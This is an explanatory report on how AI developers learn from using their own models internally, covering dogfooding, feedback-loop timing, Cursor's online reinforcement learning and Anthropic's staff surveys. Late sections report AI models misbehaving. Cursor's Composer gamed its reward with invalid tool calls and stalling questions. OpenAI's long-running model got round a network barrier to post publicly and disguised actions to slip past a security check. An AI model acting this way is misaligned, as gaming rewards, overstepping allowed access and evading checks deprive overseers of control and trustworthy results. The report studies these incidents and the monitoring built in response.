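# Internal deployment as a source of feedback for AI developers: what staff and AI agents reveal, and what only outside users show

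## What is internal deployment, and what do developers learn from users?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), let their staff use a new model to write code, analyse data and run experiments, often well before customers can use it. They also use the model in agents, where it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. When the model makes a mistake in this work, people can notice it, find the cause and improve the next version. Developers otherwise depend on the public for that kind of feedback. How much of it staff and agents can supply has become a practical question, because developers have begun to automate AI research, and a company that didn't need outside users would have one less reason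 to release its best models.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of internal deployment, which is making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that this exclusivity may be temporary or permanent. It also cites a looser definition, under which a model still counts as internal when a few outside experts have access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the exclusivity requirement and counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the same model is on public sale. This definition is arguably better for regulators, because a public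 model with write access to training code can do as much damage as a secret one. The exclusive definition is more useful for studying feedback, which requires knowing whether anyone outside the developer has used the model yet.

Public release makes a model available to customers or to the general public. Staged access falls between internal deployment and public release. The developer gives the model to a limited set of invited outsiders, either before public release or instead of it. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google took this approach in September 2026, withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Anthropic (2026) offered a single model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners.

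### The stages of a model's life

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can reflect human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, a program's check of whether the answer is right. Developers next combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, and put the system into use, first inside the company and then, perhaps, outside it. Afterwards they collect feedback and issue updates.

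These stages can overlap. Pistillo quotes company documentation showing that Anthropic's staff used several snapshots (saved intermediate versions) of Claude Opus 4.6 during its late-stage training. Developers can therefore hear colleagues' complaints about a model before they finish training it. Invited testers have tended to get access only shortly before launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that OpenAI has promised to change this, but the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

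Developers can run separate checks before each stage of deployment. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour round of testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools, according to the summary *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*. Moving from internal use to public release takes much more work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says such work includes filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal and press work, and extra training in general skills that a company's own research doesn't require, such as making slides. Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that staff at both companies have doubts about whether models they now have will be.

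### How internal use differs from use outside

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) find that internal and external deployment differ in how the system is configured, what access users have to it, and what they use it for. They focus on regulation, but each difference also affects what kinds of faults users can notice.

Configuration covers the model's safeguards and powers. Customers get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, with content filters and usage restrictions. Employees may get one with fewer of these safeguards and with powers that no customer has, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. An extreme case is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, even a harmful one, because the developer has left out or removed its training to refuse. Researchers want such versions partly because they can't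 tell from a refusal whether a model could have done the task. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the finished model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version attempted them but fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need.

Staff who work with a permissive version of a model will not run into the needless refusals or clumsy filters that irritate customers of the restricted one, so they cannot give feedback on them. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much feedback is lost this way, and Stix and colleagues call their account of the differences in safeguards speculative because they lack evidence. OpenAI provides one suggestive example in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It concedes that it first viewed GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, as an internal research artefact, and so filtered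 toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

Outsiders reach a model through a defined interface that meters and logs what they do. Insiders can sometimes rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user input), adjust its behavioural guidelines, connect it to other tools or let one AI system call on others. An engineer who dislikes some habit of the model may just change the prompt, which is quick but can remove the fault for that engineer without anyone recording it.

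Perhaps the clearest difference is in what the model is used for. Customers use it for their own purposes and have little contact with the developer's sensitive data or systems. Inside the company, the model does high-stakes work on the company's own business, especially AI research, such as designing experiments, analysing results and writing the code for the next model. Internal use therefore tests a model intensively, but on a fairly narrow range of activities.

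### Dogfooding and iterative deployment

The software industry has long called the internal use of one's own product "dogfooding". GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food* traces the word to Microsoft in the 1980s, based on the account of Paul Maritz, then a manager there. Jim Harris, a sales chief, used to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Maritz was running LAN Manager, a networking product that had no customers and was losing to Novell's, and he emailed his team that if they had no users, they would have to become their own. Coding Horror's *The Ultimate Dogfooding Story* dates the email to 1988. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the name stuck. The practice therefore began as a substitute for customers. Kromatic's *Dogfooding*, a consultancy guide, now recommends it for finding obvious breakage and unexpected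 uses, but warns that a product's own team is not a representative sample of its users. The team knows too much to have trouble where a newcomer would, and may unconsciously avoid the parts it knows to be weak.

In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI describes what it calls "iterative deployment" as gradually putting increasingly capable AI into the hands of people outside the company and helping society adjust. The argument for this practice grew out of experience with GPT-3, which outside programmers could use from June 2020. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but it then found and stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the general claim that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab",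 because researchers cannot foresee all the ways people will benefit from a model or abuse it. A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts the policy with the company's handling of GPT-2, an earlier model that it at first held back for fear of malicious use. It also acknowledges that OpenAI may one day limit a model to trusted users or controlled settings because of the risks.

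This is a company's argument for selling its product, and the evidence is the company's own. The evidence does support the claim that specialists who think hard about misuse will still guess wrong about which kinds are common. It does not show that a model must be released to the whole public to find this out. GPT-3 began as a private trial with a small group of users, and a somewhat larger group of the same sort might have revealed some of the surprises. An opinion piece in The Hill objects that nobody would accept a drug maker's plan to settle known safety problems by gradually deploying a drug to patients. The comparison is a good argument against unrestricted release. But drug makers also give new drugs to people in controlled trials before selling them, so the comparison is compatible with staged access and does not imply that testing should stay inside the laboratory.

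### The kinds of feedback that use produces

Instead of learning from use, developers can test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and produce scores that can be compared across models. But results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice, a known weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". In 2022, OpenAI gave reasons for this weakness in academic safety datasets. It said that some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped different problems together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions although the model's job was to write, and the prompts did not resemble those of real users.

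Feedback from use comes in several forms, and they do not all repair the same defect.

A bug report is a user's account of what went wrong in a particular task. Anthropic gathered informal reports of this kind during pilot use of Claude Mythos Preview. The contents list of the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) includes a heading for reports related to alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Users choose their tasks for their own reasons, whereas testers choose a benchmark's tasks in advance, so a bug report can describe a problem that no tester thought of.

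Ratings are users' quick judgments of single answers. OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect as a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, and claimed that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. Unlike a benchmark, which compares an answer with a key, a rating records the user's opinion of the answer. Users can be mistaken, or can prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

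Logs are records of use, and a trajectory is the full record of what an agent did on one task. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists "automated offline monitoring", in which software reviews the records afterwards, alongside the informal reports. Logs include failures that nobody noticed or bothered to report. However, these failures aren't labeled, so a person or another model must decide what counts as a failure, whereas a benchmark's scoring rules define this in advance.

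In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It might, for instance, give half its users a version that asks more clarifying questions and count how many in each half finish what they were doing. Unlike a benchmark, an A/B test measures what users do rather than what the model does, and it needs many users to detect a modest difference. A pilot is similar but less strict. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output as a precaution against long propaganda articles, but a pilot study of longer output showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations.

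Complaints cover more than bug reports do, since they can come from people who have never used the model. After GPT-3's release, OpenAI learned that the model had displaced some jobs in fields such as copywriting. A copywriter who loses work to a model has reason to complain even if every text it wrote was faultless, and a benchmark that scores those texts would give the model full marks.

Incidents are events in which a model did harm or came close to it. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in early internal use, the model in rare cases took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task a user had set. An average score can hide such a failure among thousands of successes. A single incident proves that the failure can happen but is a poor guide to how often it does.

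### Why users can hold up automated research

In automated AI research, agents do much of the work of building better models. They can write code at any hour and run many experiments at once, but they cannot speed up the work that people outside the company use a model for, such as a teacher's marking over a term. If a fault appears only when people use a model for their own purposes, developers have to wait until people have used it that way.

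A little arithmetic gives the size of the problem. Call one turn of the feedback loop the time from putting a model into use to putting the corrected version into use. Let *U* be the days that people must spend with the model before the fault surfaces, *R* the days for everything else (diagnosis, repair, retraining, renewed deployment), and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. One turn then takes

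*T* = *U* + *R*/*s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *U* and *R* are 30 days each, so a turn takes 60 days without AI. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the turn takes 33 days. If it makes the research a hundred times faster, the turn takes 30.3 days. The turn can never take less than *U*, so in this example the loop can't run at more than twice its old speed, however fast the research becomes.

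Kromatic estimates that a round of dogfooding takes two weeks to two months. It says AI shortens the preparation and the synthesis of notes, but friction and odd uses still take weeks of real work to appear. Formal research with human subjects has further delays. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in AI safety and ethics said the time such studies take was a barrier, and one had lost a planned experiment on human–AI interaction and the grant meant to fund it. In STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), a talk at Stanford, OpenAI's speaker said more capable models would require smaller, more frequent releases and a tighter feedback loop, but admitted that it was not yet obvious how to do that.

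The formula applies only to improvements that depend on users. An agent that makes training code run faster can time the result itself, and a developer can pursue many such improvements while it waits for public feedback. The delay users cause therefore depends on how much of a model's improvement can't be checked automatically. It also depends on who counts as a user. Kromatic argues that nobody can delegate dogfooding to an AI agent, because its value lies in the friction and confusion a person experiences. That is sound advice for a product used only by people, but agents now do some of the work with a developer's own models, and for that work *U* may be a matter of hours.

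## How much faster is feedback from inside the company?

One turn of the feedback loop has five parts. The developer prepares the model for release, waits for a fault to occur in use, notices it, diagnoses it, and puts a fixed version into use. In the formula *T* = *U* + *R*/*s*, waiting and noticing make up *U*, while preparation, diagnosis and repair make up *R*. Internal deployment can cut preparation from weeks or months to about a day, and it makes faults somewhat easier to notice and diagnose. It speeds up the repair much less. Faults can also take longer to occur internally than after a public release, because a developer has far fewer staff than customers.

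### Preparing the release

Much of the work that Patel describes before a public release goes into a press launch, a polished interface, a contract with a cloud partner and filters against misuse by strangers. A release to staff needs none of these. The 24-hour alignment review was the only delay before Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026.

The public usually gets a model weeks or months after staff do, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, as Field, Douglas and Krueger report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Staff may have used the model for only part of that time.

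Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after staff first got the model, and at that point gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In June, the general public got a newer model, Claude Fable 5, instead of Mythos Preview. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months.

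OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least 24 days before any customer did. It had paused parts of its work on the model by 10 August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised paying users access over the following days.

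Astra allows the best estimate of how much of this time went on safety and how much on product work. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment while it strengthened security, isolation and monitoring. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which draws on the Financial Times, adds that the company needed more computing capacity before it could offer Astra widely, and expected this to take days. Safety work thus seems to have taken longer than adding capacity. Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But the months up to June also gave Anthropic time to finish a newer model, so the dates don't show how long the safety work alone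 would have taken.

Internal use saves less time than these full intervals, because part of the wait before a public release is spent on internal feedback, with staff finding faults and engineers repairing them. The "iteration" in GPT-4's six months was presumably work of this kind.

Safety work has also begun to delay internal use, so a developer's staff can expect less of a head start with more dangerous models. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, along with stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level at which the company requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

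Developers differ in how much testing they do before deploying a model internally. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One said the tests were finished afterwards, and another said they were finished beforehand. A third had finished only the tests for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming (the covert pursuit of its own goals) and offensive cyber skills beforehand. One developer also reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it made the same effort for internal and external deployment. If these self-reports are accurate, some staff start giving feedback while outside testers are still at work, and others have to wait for the testers to finish.

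### Gathering use and noticing the fault

The number of users hardly matters for finding a common fault. Suppose a coding agent makes a certain mistake in one task out of twenty. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 95% at 59 tasks, and a single team could do that many in a day. Detecting rare faults and small effects takes far more use, which the public can supply sooner.

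Some faults also depend on how long a task runs and which systems the model can access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. Anthropic had found it hard to test long tasks on networked systems in advance. The one-day review therefore gave staff quick access to the model, but they had to discover some of its worst faults while using it.

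Problems are easier to notice inside the company because the people who use the model know where to report them and often care about fixing them. Cursor, which makes a coding editor and trains its own models for it, collects feedback from both staff and outside users. According to *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), Cursor's engineers use the company's models throughout the day and scrutinise their behaviour, and automated reports supplement the ones they write by hand. Outside users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and leave comments, which Cursor sorts by the weakness they describe. Software can also catch faults that nobody reports. OpenAI says that it monitors the full trajectories of Astra and similar models in internal use, including their written reasoning.

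### Diagnosing and fixing it

An engineer who gets a complaint from a colleague can ask what the colleague wanted, open the same files and run the task again. A customer who clicks a thumbs-down may leave no explanation, and the engineer usually can't ask for one. Complete logs would help in both cases, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey, only one company confirmed that it records everything staff send to a model and everything the model returns, and keeps those records for at least 30 days.

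How long a repair takes depends mainly on what the engineer has to change. Rewriting a system prompt may take minutes, although someone still has to test the new wording. Retraining the model takes just as long whether an employee or a customer found the fault. In the basic cycle, a company releases a model, collects feedback and trains the next one. Robinson describes this cycle as slow because it allows only one big training run at a time. Customers may then have to wait for the next launch, while staff can try an intermediate version sooner. Most providers release new models only every few months, as Jain (2025) notes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

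### How Anthropic tests Claude Code on its staff

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describe a fast internal feedback loop in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Wu estimates that the time between having an idea and building it has fallen from 6–12 months to perhaps a week. The team gives the result to everyone at Anthropic, a practice they call "ant fooding", and to some early customers, then revises it until people love it.

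Before the team releases a feature to the public, it must reach a minimum number of active internal users and a minimum retention rate, which is the share of people who keep using the feature after trying it. Wu says the team shouldn't ship a feature that staff drop because it is unpolished. These minimums give engineers a clear target, and staff are less likely to keep using a feature out of politeness than to praise it when asked for comments. Measuring retention takes time, though, because one afternoon of use can't show whether people will still be using a feature in two weeks.

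Bug reports come in through the company's Slack channels. Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack, can watch a channel, write a fix for each reported bug and notify the engineer who last changed that part of the code. In July 2026, 65% of the code changes merged by the product engineering team came from the internal version of Claude Tag. That figure covers more than bug fixes and was reported by people with a product to promote, but it suggests that a proposed fix no longer has to wait until an engineer is free. Human owners still review changes to the core of Claude Code by hand. For the outer layers, the team increasingly relies on automated review, and when a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the automated reviewer's tests.

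The team has also relied on staff use where it had few formal tests. When Shihipar introduced a tool that lets Claude ask the user a question, the team judged it largely by using it, because its value was partly a matter of preference.

Some features take longer. Anthropic's staff had auto mode from January 2026, and the public got it on 24 March, between seven and twelve weeks later. In this mode a second model checks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. In the meantime, the team built tests and had outside testers try to trick the agent with malicious instructions. Most of the delay seems to have been due to this security work. Lack of interest is unlikely to have caused it, because almost everyone at Anthropic now uses auto mode.

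### Feedback from a live product

Public feedback can be very quick once a product is live, as Cursor has shown. The usual claim that it is slow confuses the wait for a launch with what happens afterward.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. The company trained it on whether users accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version that Jain gives, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

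0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version into use and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if it passes. In A/B tests the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose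 by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the company reported no sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor saves time mainly because nobody has to work out why users rejected an edit. The training algorithm makes similar edits less likely. The results depend on how well the reward is designed. At first Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Engineers caught this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward.

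Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating easier to catch than a simulated environment does, because people trying to get something done won't put up with it for long. That is plausible for a broken edit, but excessive questions are harder to catch because each one may look reasonable on its own. Cursor needed both the monitoring and an engineer's diagnosis to correct that problem.

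Not every developer could match the five-hour figure, either. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks in the background. A developer that repeated a full safety assessment for each version would also need longer. The figures for Tab and Composer date from before Cursor's sale to SpaceX. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), Cursor joined SpaceX in August 2026, saying the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger models, and SpaceX renamed the app Grok Build on 30 November.

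Problems in a live product aren't always fixed quickly, either. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and kept it there until 7 April. An AI director at the chip maker AMD examined 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the model's visible thinking had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Restoring a default setting requires no retraining, so Anthropic must have spent most of those 34 days noticing the harm, tracing it to the setting or deciding to reverse it. Cursor gets a clear signal as soon as a user rejects a Tab suggestion, but users have to notice a general decline in quality before they can complain about it.

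### An illustrative fault

Wu mentions a common annoyance in which Claude Code finishes two of the five parts of a task and asks whether to continue. The table assumes that a new model does this in one task out of twenty. It compares how long a fix would take if staff found the fault, if the public found it after the new model launched, and if it appeared in a product already live. The preparation times of 1 and 42 days are based on Mythos Preview, although the release at 42 days was only to selected partners. The other figures are invented for illustration.

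| Part of loop time (days) | Staff | Public, new model | Public, live product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the release | 1 | 42 | 0 |
| Gathering enough use | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noticing the fault | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnosing it | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixing and redeploying | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **53** | **11** |

The internal loop is more than seven times as fast as the public one before launch, but only about one and a half times as fast once the product is live. For a new model, preparation takes 42 days, almost four-fifths of the public loop. Staff could complete their own loop six times in that period, so customers would probably never see this fault. In the internal loop and the live product's loop, fixing and redeploying takes the most time.

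These totals assume that engineers can fix the fault by changing the model's instructions. If they have to retrain the model and this adds 30 days, staff get the corrected version after 37 days and customers of the live product after 41, which is only about 11% longer. If automated research cuts the retraining to three days and nothing else changes, the totals fall to 10 and 14 days, and customers wait 40% longer than staff.

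## What does use by staff reveal quickly?

An AI developer's staff are good at finding faults in long technical work, because they do a lot of it with the model and know enough to judge the results. Someone who asks a model for a small program may be content if it runs, but an engineer who has to maintain the program also cares whether it is secure and whether colleagues can understand it. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) quotes a security engineer who called one proposal from Claude "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Anthropic says that only users with judgment and experience could have recognised the problem.

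Long tasks can expose faults that a short exchange would not, such as losing track of an early instruction. Between February and August 2025, the longest unbroken run of actions in an average Claude Code session at Anthropic grew from about 10 to 21, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers told Anthropic that they tend to give Claude tasks whose results are easy to verify, so they should soon notice mistakes in those tasks.

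Staff also do much of the work that a developer wants its next model to do. Building new features made up 54.6% of Claude Code use by Anthropic's pretraining team, and much of that was running extra experiments. When the model fails at such a task, the researchers trying to build a better model see the failure themselves.

Staff can also turn their own mistakes into tests. For Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, researchers searched Claude Code sessions and found 129 moments when a colleague had gone in an unhelpful direction, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had picked the better step. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's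 best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The researchers chose moments when a person had done poorly, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgment than the staff. Anthropic can still use them to compare successive models on a skill that is hard to test with invented problems.

### How an internal tool became Claude Code

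Claude Code began as a way for Anthropic to speed up its own research, Dario Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Around the beginning of 2025, he decided that the company's models had become good enough at coding to make a real difference to its research. Staff needed an interface for this, so he encouraged them to experiment without requiring any particular tool. One tool, which he thinks was first called Claude CLI (for "command-line interface"), spread quickly. Amodei reasoned that his many hundreds of staff were in some ways representative of outside programmers, and that the company should therefore launch it. Anthropic released a research preview in February 2025.

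He was right about programmers, as millions of people now use Claude Code. Amodei says that staff feedback mattered more before those users arrived. He also thinks Claude Code's origin explains why Anthropic launched a coding product and not a pharmaceutical company, since it had plenty of coders to try the product and none of the resources for making drugs.

But internal adoption was weaker evidence of outside demand than Claude Code's later success suggests. The chief executive had encouraged staff to try such tools, their colleagues had built this one, and they presumably didn't have to pay for it. Claude Code is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded. Companies rarely give interviews about tools that were popular with staff but failed outside, so it's hard to tell how often the first kind of popularity predicts the second.

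Internal adoption also couldn't show how quickly other organisations would take up the tool. Amodei says that large enterprises adopt products like Claude Code many months later than individual developers and start-ups, even though these are easy to install. The enterprises have to get legal approval and provide the product to everyone, among other things. Anthropic's own staff could start using Claude Code without most of these steps.

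Anthropic also did not foresee everyone who would want Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that people with no programming background used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Users pointed out that the tool was a general-purpose agent. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, a version for people who don't program. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Nolan that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

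Eleven months had passed since the research preview. Anthropic didn't spend all that time waiting for users to reveal the demand, and the models improved a good deal in the meantime. But building the new product took only a small part of those months, so its release date depended more on how soon somebody noticed what people were doing with the old one than on how long the new one took to build.

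In August 2025, Anthropic's non-technical employees were already using Claude Code, mostly for debugging, such as fixing network problems, and sometimes for data analysis. A product manager could have inferred from this that people who don't write code for a living would want an agent. But these employees worked at an AI company, surrounded by engineers who could help them get started, and their technical tasks wouldn't have suggested uses like the tomato plants.

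### What Anthropic's staff said about Claude

The most detailed published account of staff use is the study in which Anthropic quoted its security engineer. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%.

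More than half nevertheless said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have counted only tasks that needed no checking, while others may have included tasks that needed a quick look. Either way, much of the work they did with Claude required supervision, and their reasons for supervising it reveal a good deal about its faults.

Some staff spent much more time on a task with Claude than they would have without it, because they had to debug and clean up its code and work to understand code they hadn't written. Others said that Claude lacked their background knowledge of their team's code. Explaining all of it could take longer than doing the job, and one engineer said they probably wouldn't bother with Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. Staff also made design decisions themselves when these depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. They reported the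 smallest productivity gains for design and planning.

These complaints need different fixes. A complaint about missing background suggests giving the model better access to a team's documents and past decisions, but that would not make its code tidier.

Some employees worried that they would become worse at noticing such faults. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervision, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose if they rely on it too much. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to work without AI. Some occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice. If the worry is justified, a developer can't assume that its staff will remain as good at finding faults as they were when they wrote most of the code themselves.

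The productivity figures deserve less confidence than the complaints. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from posts in internal Slack channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people, and employees with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer. Their answers weren't anonymous, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, begins by asking for the respondent's name. It later asks people to recall how they worked twelve months earlier. Anthropic reports one measure that doesn't depend on memory or opinion, a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But engineers can also raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

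The study is also old for this field, since the best models available to respondents were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The closest thing to a follow-up is *When AI builds itself*, which includes a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show that a 50% gain grew to 300% in seven months.

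At least one of the old complaints may no longer hold. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the middle of 2026. Staff also correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. In May 2026, a Claude model that reviewed the sessions judged 76% of those on the most open-ended tasks successful, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as successful only if it clearly finished the task without corrections, so staff still ran into trouble in nearly a quarter of these sessions.

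### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, disclosed that the company had paused internal access to the model because it had behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

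Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction and went back to the user. This one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI set it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a way around the barrier meant to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in theirs.

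On another problem, the model tried to recover private answers that other systems had submitted. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing to get past the check. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that when a model works for hours or days, approving or blocking single actions is not enough, and someone also has to assess the actions together.

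The contest entry was part of an internal evaluation. The important difference from earlier testing was probably that the model had a long, open-ended task and real tools, and the staff running it could see what it did, rather than that an employee needed the result. OpenAI doesn't say whether a person or monitoring software first noticed either incident. It credits the discovery to limited, monitored access, which suggests that simply giving a model to all staff would have been a poorer way to learn the same thing.

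OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents. After finding that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made the model's past actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures. The model also may not have attempted the same actions again, because its behaviour varies from run to run and OpenAI could not recreate the situations perfectly. By 20 July, limited access had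 been back for several weeks without any serious evasion that OpenAI knew of.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the contest incident at least ten weeks after it happened, which dates the incident to about 11 May at the latest. OpenAI gives no exact dates for the pause, but the repair seems to have taken at least weeks, whereas the fault had appeared within an hour. Transformer points out that no law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, and the withdrawal was a loss for the people who used it. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress.

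### Why staff can be poor judges

Staff may think well of a system because they helped build it, because they own shares in the company, or because reporting a serious fault could mean losing a tool their team relies on. A colleague can check a particular bug report by running the task again. This bias matters more when staff judge how useful or capable a model is overall, because they have to imagine how their work would have gone without the model.

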